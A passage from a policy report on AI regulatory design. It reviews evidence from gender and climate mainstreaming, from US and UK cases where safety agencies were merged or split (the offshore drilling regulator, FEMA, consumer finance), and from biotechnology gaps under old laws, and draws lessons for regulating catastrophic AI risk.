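These banks may still have done more for women in total than they did in 2012. Coverage doubled at the Asian Development Bank, so the total amount of useful work there rose unless the average project became less than half as useful. The evaluations have too little data on results to settle this. The Asian Development Bank is the only multilateral development bank that rates gender results when a project ends, and even it does not fully capture them, as one of its evaluators acknowledged in DevelopmentAid's *Independent Evaluation report urges ADB to deepen gender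 equality initiatives*.

The Center for Global Development recommends that the banks drop blanket mainstreaming and put more resources into a smaller number of priority operations. Existing staff in existing departments would still do the work, so the recommendation is more an argument against spreading a task evenly than for creating a separate agency.

### The EU budget: few gender aims and inflated climate spending

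The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, has examined two attempts to build a general aim into the whole EU budget. The first report, *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021), covers 2014 to early 2021. The treaties oblige the EU to promote equality between women and men in all its activities. Yet only four of 58 spending programmes had promoting gender equality as an explicit objective, and 29 of the more than 1,000 indicators the European Commission used to track the programmes concerned gender. The Commission also assesses the likely effects of its major proposals in advance, but only six of the 129 assessments its scrutiny board checked in 2017 and 2018 mentioned gender.

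Part of the problem was weak accountability. The Commission had assigned a group of representatives from its departments to steer and monitor gender mainstreaming, but the group lacked the authority to do so effectively. Few of its members were formally responsible for gender equality even in their own departments. Outside the justice department, which led the group, only the development aid department had a dedicated gender unit. It was also the only department with objectives for integrating gender equality into its policies in its strategic plan. Even the justice department's plans for 2016 to 2020 did not make gender mainstreaming an objective. The development aid department's gender unit may have led to its objectives, or the department may have created both because gender equality was already a priority there.

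The auditors found that detailed legal requirements helped. The regulation for the EU's regional, social and rural funds required national authorities to consider gender at every stage, and all 12 programmes the auditors examined in Spain and Romania contained a gender analysis. Even with these requirements, the authorities complied more often when preparing a programme than when running it, and their reports had no information on results.

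Direct payments to farmers were worth more than €300 billion over seven years, but the rules for them contained no gender requirement. Swedish data indicated that in 2019 women made up 16% of applicants but received 7% of the money. Payments depend on land area, so several things may explain the difference. Swedish officials normally use the budget to correct inequalities between women and men, but they said they could not do so with these payments because they only carry out a policy that the EU has designed. They had the expertise and apparently the will to act but not the power, so the problem was not that anyone had diluted the aim. A regulator is in the same position when its statute covers only the product and the danger lies in the model.

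Climate policy had a numerical target, which gender policy lacked. The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that this figure was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was around 13%.

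The Commission had not tracked what the money achieved. It had counted each type of spending according to its expected contribution to climate aims, with all of the money counted if the contribution was significant, 40% if moderate and none if negligible. More than 80% of the overstatement came from farm funding. Farmers who receive direct payments must follow certain rules on matters such as soil erosion or lose part of their money. Because of these rules, the Commission counted a fifth of a large block of payments as making a moderate contribution, which added 40% of that fifth, or €17.5 billion, to reported climate spending. The auditors considered the real contribution negligible, partly because the penalties were usually far smaller than the Commission had assumed and some farmers received only a warning. Farming accounted for half of all reported climate spending, but its emissions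 had not fallen since 2010.

The target may nevertheless have done some good. The auditors estimated that up to €144 billion still went to climate action, though they called their figures indicative. In November 2022 they compared the EU's cross-cutting priorities for the first time, using 11 programmes that covered 90% of payments under four budget headings, according to The Brussels Times' *The Commission needs to improve budget reporting on cross-cutting policy priorities*. Gender equality was the least well covered, according to EUobserver's *Gender equality least-included goal in EU budget, auditors find*. Unlike climate and biodiversity, it had no spending target.

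A target seems to help keep an aim on the agenda, but it also gives departments a reason to relabel what they already do. If a rule reserved a fifth of a regulator's staff time for catastrophic risk, an energy regulator might count its ordinary work on power cuts toward that share. Someone outside the regulator would need to check what it counted.

### Climate adaptation and environmental policy

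The best-known figures on mainstreaming come from *Mainstreaming climate adaptation* (Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 87 peer-reviewed papers describing 140 cases, about half of them in Europe. A typical case might be a city that accounts for flood risk in its urban planning. Mainstreaming led to outputs, such as new goals or procedures, in 98% of the cases, but to outcomes in only 51%. The reviewers called this difference an implementation gap. They also recorded whether each paper's researchers judged the results effective, and found few effective outcomes in any group of countries, rich or poor.

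Runhaar and colleagues also looked at how governments had promoted adaptation:

- In 86% of cases they changed plans, regulations or other formal rules.
- In 73% they changed job descriptions, budgets or the structure of departments.
- In 54% they promoted cooperation between departments or with outside organisations.
- In 37% a higher authority gave directed support, for example by providing money for the purpose, training staff or assigning responsibilities.

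Outputs were effective mainly where governments had combined several of these. In the four policy sectors with the most cases, 65% to 90% of the successes combined the first three.

The reviewers concluded that mainstreaming was largely voluntary, and expected that stricter requirements from above, together with enough money, would help. Their data support this expectation only weakly. The papers they reviewed most often attributed success to political commitment and difficulties to a lack of money, but directed support was not especially common among the cases with effective outputs.

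Where outputs had not led to any measures, the most common reason given in the papers was poor coordination between departments, followed closely by a lack of money. Unclear mandates and entrenched routines also ranked high. A lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, so if AI is similar, training a regulator's staff in AI would not by itself get them to act.

Readers of this literature often meet the "dilution" objection in the same review. Runhaar and colleagues attribute it to Liberatore, who wrote in 1997 about the barriers to building sustainable development into EU policy. As they present it, the worry is that an aim loses force without the specialised responsibilities, separate funding and clear legal framework of a dedicated approach. Others have added that the issue becomes less visible.

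The 2020 review, which covers environmental policy in general, gives the objection more support. Runhaar and colleagues identified 97 cases from 70 papers, mostly concerning energy, transport and farming. Again, 97% had produced outputs, but only 21 cases had outcomes. In 31 cases, though, the original researchers had apparently not studied outcomes, and about a third of the remaining 66 had them.

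The reviewers also graded how far sector policies had adopted environmental aims in the 94 cases with outputs. In 40%, the policies fell short of the lowest grade, which required departments to avoid contradicting environmental aims or to compensate for the damage. Another 36% reached that grade. In 12%, environmental aims had roughly equal standing with the sector's own, and in 1% they came first. One of the underlying studies found that British transport policy lost more of its environmental content at each step from formulation to implementation.

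Some ways of promoting environmental aims led to action more often than others.

| Means of promoting environmental aims | Cases with outputs | Cases that also had outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial and procedural tools, such as monitoring and reporting | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| Voluntary schemes | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| Organisational structures and resources | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Economic incentives | 25 | 6 | 24% |
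| Information and communication | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| Constitutional or legal provisions | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| Top-down regulation | 64 | 10 | 16% |

Most cases appear in several rows because governments combined these means, and the numbers are small, so the percentages are only suggestive. A department that sets up careful monitoring may also have been more committed from the start. The low figures for law and regulation may be compatible with the EU auditors' finding that detailed legal requirements helped, though the two seem to conflict. In Spain and Romania, the law got officials to prepare gender analyses, but the auditors could not find results. Runhaar and colleagues similarly suggest that formal requirements matter more for getting an aim into a policy than for getting it carried out.

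### Whether a dedicated programme would have done better

Mainstreaming can reasonably be defended on the grounds that half of the adaptation cases did lead to real measures, and nobody knows what the figure would have been for dedicated programmes. Governments also fail to carry out plans that belong to a single agency, and without knowing how often, one cannot say whether 51% is bad. Only 12 of the 87 papers on adaptation reported on experience with both approaches, and the review does not use them to compare success rates.

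In a rough comparison, the separate women's offices that preceded gender mainstreaming did no better. Risby and Todd note that evaluations from that earlier period described similar tools and problems. The Dutch government, for example, launched a programme for women in development in 1987, with specialists in its embassies and plans for each sector and country. In 1991 evaluators found that embassy and ministry staff knew the plans but didn't use them, and that most project staff hadn't heard of them. Later attempts to solve the problem by adding specialists or creating gender units also disappointed, because the specialists had no power over operations. In both periods, the people responsible for the aim could not make anyone else act on it.

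Minto and Mergaert compared policy evaluation, the systematic assessment of whether policies work, with gender mainstreaming in the European Commission. The Commission adopted evaluation in the 1980s and gender mainstreaming in the 1990s, and both were supposed to run through every department. The researchers looked at formal adoption, structures and procedures, quality, accountability and stability, and found that evaluation had become a normal part of the Commission's work while gender mainstreaming had not. They think this is because evaluation suited officials who saw themselves as neutral and efficient, whereas gender equality looked political and challenged how the organisation worked. They chose the two cases because they already knew that evaluation had the higher status, so the comparison can't show how often such practices succeed, but it does show that a task can become routine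 across an organisation when its staff regard it as part of doing their job well.

Many governments combine specialised and integrated administration. Some German authorities used climate funding to employ adaptation officers, whose job was to get adaptation into ordinary local planning. Elsewhere, national or city adaptation plans contain instructions for other departments. In their 2020 review, Runhaar and colleagues argue that it is probably a mistake to ask which approach is better in general. In their view, Britain's climate policy needs a specialist climate committee, but the committee would achieve little if energy, farming and planning policy ignored the climate. They suspect that the design of each arrangement matters more than which one a government chooses. The evidence is consistent with this view but too thin to confirm it.

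### What carries over to AI regulators

Most of these studies concern positive aims added to the work of bodies that spend money or draw up plans. AI regulators deal with hazards and have legal powers over the firms that cause them. A gender adviser at a development bank had to persuade a colleague to redesign a loan, whereas a financial regulator can order a bank to change its systems.

The difference matters less for dilution than one might expect, because evaporation mostly happened inside the agencies, when managers reassigned the specialists' posts or stopped asking about the aim. A regulator's managers can do the same, however much power the regulator has over firms. The evidence therefore gives good reason to worry about staff time and priorities within a regulator, but it is a poor basis for predicting how the regulator would treat a company once it had decided to act.

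Development banks' "safeguard" policies, which are meant to prevent projects from doing harm, are one kind of cross-cutting duty that resembles hazard regulation. In 2005 the World Bank's evaluators noted that a series of reviews checked compliance with safeguards while staff were preparing a project, and that gender policy had no equivalent. In 2010 the Inter-American Development Bank decided to treat gender partly as a safeguard, which obliged its staff to prevent or reduce harm as well as promote equality. These examples show that an organisation with many tasks can make every decision pass a compulsory check, though they don't prove that safeguards work better. Regulators that license products or firms could apply such a check at the licensing stage they already have.

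Climate adaptation is also closer to AI risk than gender policy is, since floods and heatwaves can kill many people. Papers in the 2017 review often credited a recent disaster with prompting action, although Runhaar and colleagues expected the effect to be short-lived. Regulators of catastrophic AI risk cannot wait for a disaster, so they would have to learn from near misses, which attract less attention. The review also found relatively few reports of mainstreaming in housing, transport and telecommunications, where decisions last for decades and preparation is especially important. The small number of reports could reflect what academics chose to study.

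The concentration of gender work in education and health suggests that AI work is likely to take hold where it fits a regulator's existing job. An energy regulator can readily see why it should worry about an AI-assisted attack on the grid, because it already works to prevent blackouts. In this respect, catastrophic risk may be easier to mainstream than gender equality was, since it fits the way safety regulators see themselves. But the same energy regulator has no obvious reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If every regulator concentrates on the AI risks closest to its existing work, the risks that none of them sees as its job will get the least attention, even if all of them are conscientious.

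Almost every case in both reviews had produced a plan, a rule or a procedure, so the existence of one is very little evidence of what happens next. This is a reason to distrust such outputs as evidence about AI, though they are commonly used that way. Guidance on AI from a regulator such as Ofgem is an output. To find an outcome, an evaluator would need to check whether a power company has changed anything, for example by testing whether its staff can run the network with the AI switched off.

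Counting how many regulators have an AI strategy could be misleading. The development banks reached nearly every project by accepting a low minimum standard, which may have been worthwhile for gender equality, where many small improvements add up. For catastrophic risk, a few thorough investigations of the most dangerous systems are probably worth more than a page on AI in every regulator's annual plan. A minister who asks all regulators to report on AI should expect those short entries, not thorough investigations.

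Evaporation would also be harder to notice with catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator of gender policy can count girls in school or women who receive farm payments, although many agencies didn't collect the data. With catastrophic risk, a diligent regulator and an idle one have the same record in most years. Evaluators would probably learn more by asking about staffing and training, which is how the disappearance of DFID's courses was discovered, than from any results the regulator could report.

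## Case histories of safety oversight that was divided, merged or separated

Governments have often moved responsibility for hazards and disasters from one body to another. Four such cases, three American and one British, are closer to AI oversight than most of the cases in the mainstreaming studies. In each, critics or investigators concluded that a body with other duties had neglected protection or preparation.

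### Consumer finance before 2010

Before the financial crisis, no American federal agency existed solely to protect borrowers and savers. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, shared that job with three other bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in general. Of the four histories, this one most resembles the sectoral approach to AI, because each regulator had part of a duty that was not the main job of any of them.

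Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?*, a 2017 book on American regulators, explains that after the housing market collapsed, reformers concluded that the agencies responsible for consumer protection had collectively ignored it and concentrated on their core roles. Critics made a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, arguing that monetary policy took up too much of its attention and that it might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own policy mistakes. Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, who both chaired the Federal Reserve, defended combining the two roles, arguing that supervising banks gave it expertise and data that a central bank needs.

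In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve, adding a vice chairman to give it more weight, but moved consumer protection to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau was formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the president chose its director, and the Federal Reserve's board could not review its rules, enforcement or budget. Just over a year after its creation, the bureau had more than $350 million to spend.

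Lack of legal power explains at most part of the earlier neglect. The Federal Reserve revised its rules on mortgage disclosures and banned certain lending practices before Dodd-Frank passed, so it could have acted sooner. The complaint was mainly about its priorities. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, cite research suggesting that a regulator faces trade-offs when it must both oversee risk across the financial sector and protect consumers from predatory lending. Both tasks are regulatory, as AI oversight would be for a bank supervisor.

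It is harder to say how much the division of the duty mattered, because Congress changed the mission, the leadership and the funding source at the same time. A consumer division inside the Federal Reserve with a protected budget, which nobody tried, might have done just as well.

### The offshore drilling regulator

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing, killed 11 workers. An estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil then flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, a national commission concluded that the MMS had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling and lacked the resources and technical expertise to make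 it safe. By October 2011 the department had divided the agency's work among three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

The department had created the MMS in 1982 to correct an earlier case of neglect. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan recounts how the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, used to collect oil and gas royalties through 11 regional offices that worked independently. A commission accused the Survey of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The MMS therefore put its revenue staff, mostly tax and business professionals, in Colorado, far from the engineers and inspectors on the Gulf coast.

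Revenue collection probably did not corrupt safety inspection, though many commentators believed after the spill that it had. The two groups operated almost as separate organisations. If anything, they were too far apart, and the revenue staff had trouble getting production data from their offshore colleagues. But leasing and safety staff worked closely together, so pressure to lease more of the seabed could more easily affect safety.

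Carrigan traces most of that pressure to politicians and the public. He counted the non-budget congressional hearings at which staff of the MMS or its successors testified.

| Period | Hearings | Hearings that covered regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 |

Even the one hearing in the middle period was mostly about another agency's regulation of drilling on land. Congress's auditors also focused on revenue. From 1986 to 2009 they published 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection, seven on its management of offshore energy, and eight on both. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts, because uncollected money is easier to count than blowouts that never happened. But the neglect began with the agency's overseers, and the same Congress would have overseen a safety agency with no other duties.

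The good safety record probably made the neglect easier. American offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the decade before. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". The MMS and the industry had worked on plans for managing safety hazards since the early 1990s, and the agency began preparing a rule in 2006. Companies did not have to adopt such plans until the government issued the rule in October 2010, after the disaster.

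Breaking up the MMS changed less than it appeared to. The new leasing and safety bureaus had separate budgets but kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and a task force identified at least 49 ways in which they depended on each other. Carrigan considers the reform largely symbolic.

In July 2026 the Department of the Interior partly reversed the separation. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put leasing and safety back into one bureau and left revenue separate. The department argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed operational failures by companies, not the organisation of the MMS. The national commission did call a "failure of industry management" the root cause, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) reports. But investigators also found that combining leasing and safety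 had created "a confusion of goals" and left the agency more open to outside pressure, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

The commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless", while Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety. The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%. If safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused it.

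### Disaster relief inside the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security is an awkward case for the view that a body should have one job, which the first two histories seem to support. Congress created the department after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly to protect the country from terrorism, and in 2003 it absorbed 22 existing agencies. One was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after hurricanes and floods. Natural disasters had been central to FEMA's work, but inside the department they competed with terrorism for money and attention.

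In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. The federal response was slow and disorganised, and many critics blamed FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security. The department had moved preparedness work out of FEMA. In 2006 Congress returned that work and required the department to keep FEMA as a distinct body.

The Coast Guard protects the marine environment and enforces safety rules at sea, as well as guarding the coast. Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes how budget changes, new missions and reorganisation constrained its regulatory work after it joined the Department of Homeland Security. Legislators from both parties had foreseen this and tried unsuccessfully to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

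Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, suggest that earlier reorganisations, such as Carter's creation of the Department of Energy, also reflected presidents' efforts to gain more control over agencies, including over functions not directly connected to the reorganisation's stated purpose. If they are right, the stated purpose of a new department is a poor guide to what will happen to the duties it inherits.

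FEMA's failure may have had causes other than the merger. Its director in 2005 was a political appointee who had little background in disaster management before joining the agency. Carrigan and Poole report that American agencies under political appointees received lower performance ratings than those under career officials, apparently because many appointees had limited relevant experience. The levees were also weak, and the state and city made mistakes. Katrina is therefore better evidence that a merger can lower a task's priority than that this merger caused the deaths.

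Even so, a dedicated body can dilute attention to a task. Suppose a government moved the people who test models for help with pathogens into a large AI department that also dealt with deepfakes, copyright and unemployment. The testers might have to compete for attention much as they would inside an energy regulator. If they had previously worked in a small institute that did nothing else, their work could get less attention than before.

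### A lead department for pandemics

Britain plans for many emergencies by putting one ministry in charge of each, under the "lead government department" model. The Department of Health and Social Care was the lead for pandemics in England, according to NHS Providers (2024), a membership body for health service trusts. The model resembles the usual remedy when many bodies share a duty, which is to name one of them as responsible.

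Naming a lead did not prevent failure in the UK's preparations for a pandemic. More than 200,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined how well the country had prepared. Starmer (2024), then the prime minister, told Parliament that the report had found the country under-prepared, and that its processes, planning and policy had failed citizens in all four nations. The inquiry also found the planning structures too complex. The government had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it had prepared only for influenza, according to Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024).

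The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect most of society at once, and giving the lead to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. A health ministry can order vaccines and plan hospital beds, but it doesn't run schools or borders and can't instruct the ministries that do. The inquiry's *About this module* also lists a review to reduce the number of planning bodies within months, and a clear-out of subordinate committees within two years.

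A regulator that led on AI catastrophes could have the same difficulty. Suppose Britain gave the job to Ofgem and a model then began to malfunction in hospitals as well as power companies. Ofgem could warn the medicines regulator but not order it to act. Someone would need authority over both, or at least be able to get a quick decision from a minister who had it.

The focus on influenza was a different kind of mistake, and a stronger lead might not have corrected it. If the Cabinet Office had been in charge and had made the same assumption, departments would have been better coordinated but still planned for the wrong disease. Landau's argument for overlap has some force here, since a second group of planners with a different list of threats might have noticed the omission. The inquiry wanted fewer committees, which may well have been right for getting decisions made but isn't obviously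 the best way to discover that a shared assumption is wrong.

The UK government said in its January 2025 response that a wider review of national resilience would consider the inquiry's recommendations. The inquiry's remedy is a judgement about what would have worked in 2020, because nobody can observe how a Cabinet Office lead would have handled the same virus.

### Disasters as a biased sample

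All four histories are documented because something went badly wrong. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but when several bodies share a duty for thirty years without a disaster, nobody commissions a report to find out why. Cases collected from inquiries will therefore include many examples of shared oversight that failed and very few that worked.

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), the doctoral dissertation that preceded the book, identified 49 American federal agencies that regulate. Of these, 38 also had some other kind of programme and 11 only regulated. If disasters struck these regulators at random, about 78% of the disasters would involve a regulator with several missions, and the chance that three in a row did would be 47%.

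The book opens with three such disasters: the financial crisis, the oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Japanese proportions may differ from the American ones, but the three cases together would be unsurprising even if an agency's structure made no difference.

Reforms made after a disaster are also weak evidence of its cause. The Department of the Interior announced the break-up of the MMS about a month after the explosion, while oil was still leaking and long before the national commission reported. Carrigan points out that such reforms suggest policymakers blamed structure, or thought reorganising was a workable response to public anger.

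Defenders of shared oversight can make the opposite mistake and treat quiet years as proof of success. The MMS went 28 years without a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. Suppose such a disaster happens on average every 50 years under a good regulator and every 25 years under a poor one. The chance of 28 quiet years is then about 57% under the good regulator and 32% under the poor one. Because the quiet record is less than twice as likely under the good regulator, it should make an observer only somewhat more confident in the MMS. Existing AI regulators have worked on the subject for much less time.

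### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

One way to avoid the selection problem is to compare agencies whether or not they have had a disaster. Carrigan did this with ratings from the White House budget office, which assessed nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He used only the part of each rating that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals, and combined the ratings of 1,062 programmes, weighted by their funding, into a score from 0 to 100 for each of 144 agencies.

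| Type of agency | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about the same size after Carrigan allowed for funding and political leaning, and when he compared agencies within the same department.

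But the mixed agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so on average they did about equally badly at both. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that agencies neglect regulation in favour of a more popular task. Some agencies may have neglected regulation while others neglected their other work, which would cancel out in the averages. Or combining the two kinds of work may have made both harder.

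Carrigan used a survey of federal employees to test whether confusion about goals helped explain the difference in performance between mixed agencies and the other groups. In mixed agencies, 29% strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in the other groups. This confusion accounted for some of the difference, but it wasn't the most important factor. Agencies can reduce confusion by separating the staff who work on different missions, as the MMS did with its revenue office. But separation makes it harder to share information, and sharing information is often the reason for combining the missions.

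The administration rated its own programmes, and under George W. Bush it gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. The difference in political reputation between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing missions. Carrigan's controls should remove most of that bias, but only 11 agencies were pure regulators, so their high average is uncertain. High ratings also don't rule out a catastrophe, since a programme could meet every annual goal the year before one.

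The study applies only partly to AI. Carrigan's mixed agencies combine regulation with other work, such as leasing land or providing services, whereas a bank supervisor that takes on AI adds one kind of regulation to another. Most of the non-regulatory combinations he tested did not significantly lower performance. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, links having more programmes to worse performance, which suggests that the problem may not be limited to agencies that mix regulation with other work. Together the two studies give some support to the worry about adding AI to a regulator's work, but they can't show how large the effect would be.

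Carrigan doesn't recommend separating every mission, because some tasks need close coordination. Political pressure can also determine which mission an agency favours, and reorganising the agency won't necessarily remove that pressure. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he described a costly cycle in which politicians break up an agency after a disaster and reunite it some twenty years later. The offshore regulator has since nearly completed such a cycle, with a merger in 1982, a split in 2010 and 2011, and a partial merger in 2026.

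### The nuclear regulator and the charge of excessive caution

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the best-known American example of a separate safety regulator. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and oversaw its safety. After years of complaints that the agency's safety programmes weren't rigorous enough, Congress split it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different bodies. The nuclear commission is an obvious precedent for an AI regulator with a single mission, since it oversees one dangerous technology and has no duty to help the industry grow. Even under the new commission, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, although it released little radiation.

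Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission say it is too cautious, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about the MMS. They argue that a regulator responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity a new reactor would produce, so it has good reason to ask for one more study. American utilities have completed few reactors ordered after the mid-1970s. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

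Carrigan's scores can't settle this dispute. A Cato Institute review of the book noted that a heavy-handed regulator could score well even while efficiently destroying an industry. The high average for pure regulators could therefore include some that were too strict. The same review reported critics' complaints that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had repeatedly exceeded its legal powers, and noted that Congress overturned one of its rules in 2017.

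Defenders of the nuclear commission reply that regulation is only one reason so few reactors were built. In the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, while high interest rates and poor management made construction very expensive. In the 2010s, the commission licensed several reactors that utilities then decided not to build. Slow licensing can also raise costs, so the commission may still be partly responsible, but these other causes make the small number of new reactors a poor measure of excessive caution.

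Defenders can also point out that a legislature can make a safety regulator less cautious without asking it to promote the industry again. For instance, it can set deadlines for decisions or require the regulator to consider what society loses when a project doesn't go ahead. These requirements bring back some of the competition between goals that the split removed, though probably less than a duty to promote nuclear power would.

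An AI regulator could make more harmful mistakes than a nuclear regulator, both in approving dangerous systems and in blocking safe ones. A reactor stays in one place and mostly makes electricity, whereas a company can copy a model in hours and sell it for thousands of purposes. If the regulator approved a dangerous model, it might be unable to recall every copy. If it blocked a safe one, it would also block the products other firms would have built on it, such as tools for reading scans or planning maintenance, and it would probably never learn of them. A regulator confined to catastrophic capabilities would have fewer occasions to block a safe model than one that had to approve every use.

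## New risks placed under old laws in biotechnology and cybersecurity

In most of those histories, an agency neglected a duty it had. But when a hazard is so new that no legislature had it in mind, nobody clearly has a duty to address it. The United States has twice relied mainly on existing laws to handle such a hazard, first for genetically engineered organisms and later for cyberattacks on essential services. If critics of the sectoral approach to AI are right, we would expect regulators to have missed some of the dangers that no existing law fit.

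### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

In 1986 the White House science office issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (Barbero, Boling and colleagues, 2016) explains that the framework left engineered products mainly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture. The original text, in a copy held by the agriculture department's animal and plant health service (APHIS), describes existing statutes as a "basic network of agency jurisdiction". Its drafters expected to modify the arrangement as they gained experience.

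A product's use determines which agency regulates it. The EPA, for example, regulates an engineered microbe as a pesticide if a company sells it to kill pests, so the company deals with officials who already know about pesticides.

By 1985 a committee of 18 agencies had concluded that existing statutes did not adequately cover biotechnology research, according to a law review article by Fogelman. The Toxic Substances Control Act applied to a "chemical substance", which might not include a living organism. The Federal Plant Pest Act applied only to organisms that harmed plants. The workplace safety regulator decided to wait for evidence of hazards before writing any rules.

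Companies have complained of the opposite problem. Because biotechnology products have varied uses, it is often unclear which agency is responsible, and National Law Review's *Modernizing and Coordinating the Regulatory System of Biotechnology Products* attributes overregulation and unnecessary costs to this uncertainty. Both complaints can be true of the same system, since agencies' powers may overlap in some areas and leave gaps in others.

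A White House text reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *White House releases coordinated summary for all US biotechnology regulation* (2017) calls the January 2017 update the first comprehensive summary of the three agencies' roles in 30 years. In early 2016, the agencies had commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to identify the new types of product likely to appear within five to ten years and any that might pose different types of risk from existing products. Regular studies of this kind could help regulators find gaps before companies do.

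### An engineered grass without a plant pest

In 2011 a company found a gap in the agriculture department's authority over engineered crops. That authority came largely from the department's job of controlling plant pests, such as bacteria, fungi and insects that damage plants. Under its rules, an engineered plant was a "regulated article" if the plant itself, the source of its new genes or the organism used to insert them was a plant pest, or might be one. For years the department could regulate nearly every engineered crop in the country because most companies happened to use genes or tools from microbes, as Voosen (2011) explained in *In major shift, USDA clears way for GM bluegrass*.

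Scotts Miracle-Gro then developed a Kentucky bluegrass for lawns that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The new genetic material came from corn, rice and Arabidopsis, a small plant common in laboratories, and the company inserted it with a gene gun instead of a microbe. APHIS announced in *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered* (2011) that the grass was not a regulated article, so Scotts could sell it without federal approval and run field trials without permits. Pollack's *U.S.D.A. Ruling on Bluegrass Stirs Cries of Lax Regulation* (2011) reports that a different engineered grass had previously escaped from company test plots and established itself in the wild.

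The obvious worry about such a grass is that it will spread and be hard to kill. That risk is the same whether a bacterium or a gene gun delivered the gene, but the department's rules depended on the method. In January 2012 Scotts asked about the regulatory status of another bluegrass, made with a gene gun and plant genes, according to a letter from APHIS. A company that knows which ingredient triggers a rule can avoid the rule by leaving that ingredient out.

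The US Department of Agriculture assessed the engineered bluegrass under its power over noxious weeds, and concluded in APHIS's *Noxious Weeds Program Proposed Rules* that the grass would not do enough harm to justify regulation. Officials therefore did examine the main danger, and they judged it to be small. This makes it slightly too strong to say, as the critic Mellon does in the Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass*, that a plant with no potential to become a pest could "escape regulation entirely". But the bluegrass did not need the permits that other engineered crops needed before a field trial.

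The department was also partly responsible for the gap. Congress had passed a broader Plant Protection Act in 2000, covering weeds as well as pests, but the new statute had not closed the gap because 11 years later the department was still working on regulations under it.

### Mosquitoes claimed by two agencies

The biotechnology company Oxitec had a different problem, because two agencies could claim authority over the engineered mosquitoes it wanted to release to reduce wild populations. The FDA could treat an engineered animal as containing a new animal drug, while the EPA could treat a mosquito that suppresses other mosquitoes as a pesticide. A law firm called the situation a "jurisdictional quagmire", according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Inside EPA Quotes B&C Memorandum on EPA, FDA Jurisdiction* (2017).

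The agencies resolved it in October 2017 with an FDA guidance document, *Mosquito-Related Products*. Under the guidance, the EPA regulates products meant to control the size of a mosquito population, and the FDA keeps authority over those meant to prevent or treat disease, including products that make mosquitoes less able to pass on a pathogen. Oxitec announced that it would apply to the EPA, as SynBioBeta reported.

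This repair required no new statute or agency, because both agencies already had powers that plausibly covered the mosquitoes and only the boundary between them was unclear. The boundary is still a little odd. A company's stated purpose decides which agency examines its insects, even though people mostly want fewer mosquitoes because mosquitoes spread disease. Either way, an agency does examine them, whereas the bluegrass went unexamined under the plant pest rules.

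### Who screens orders for synthetic DNA

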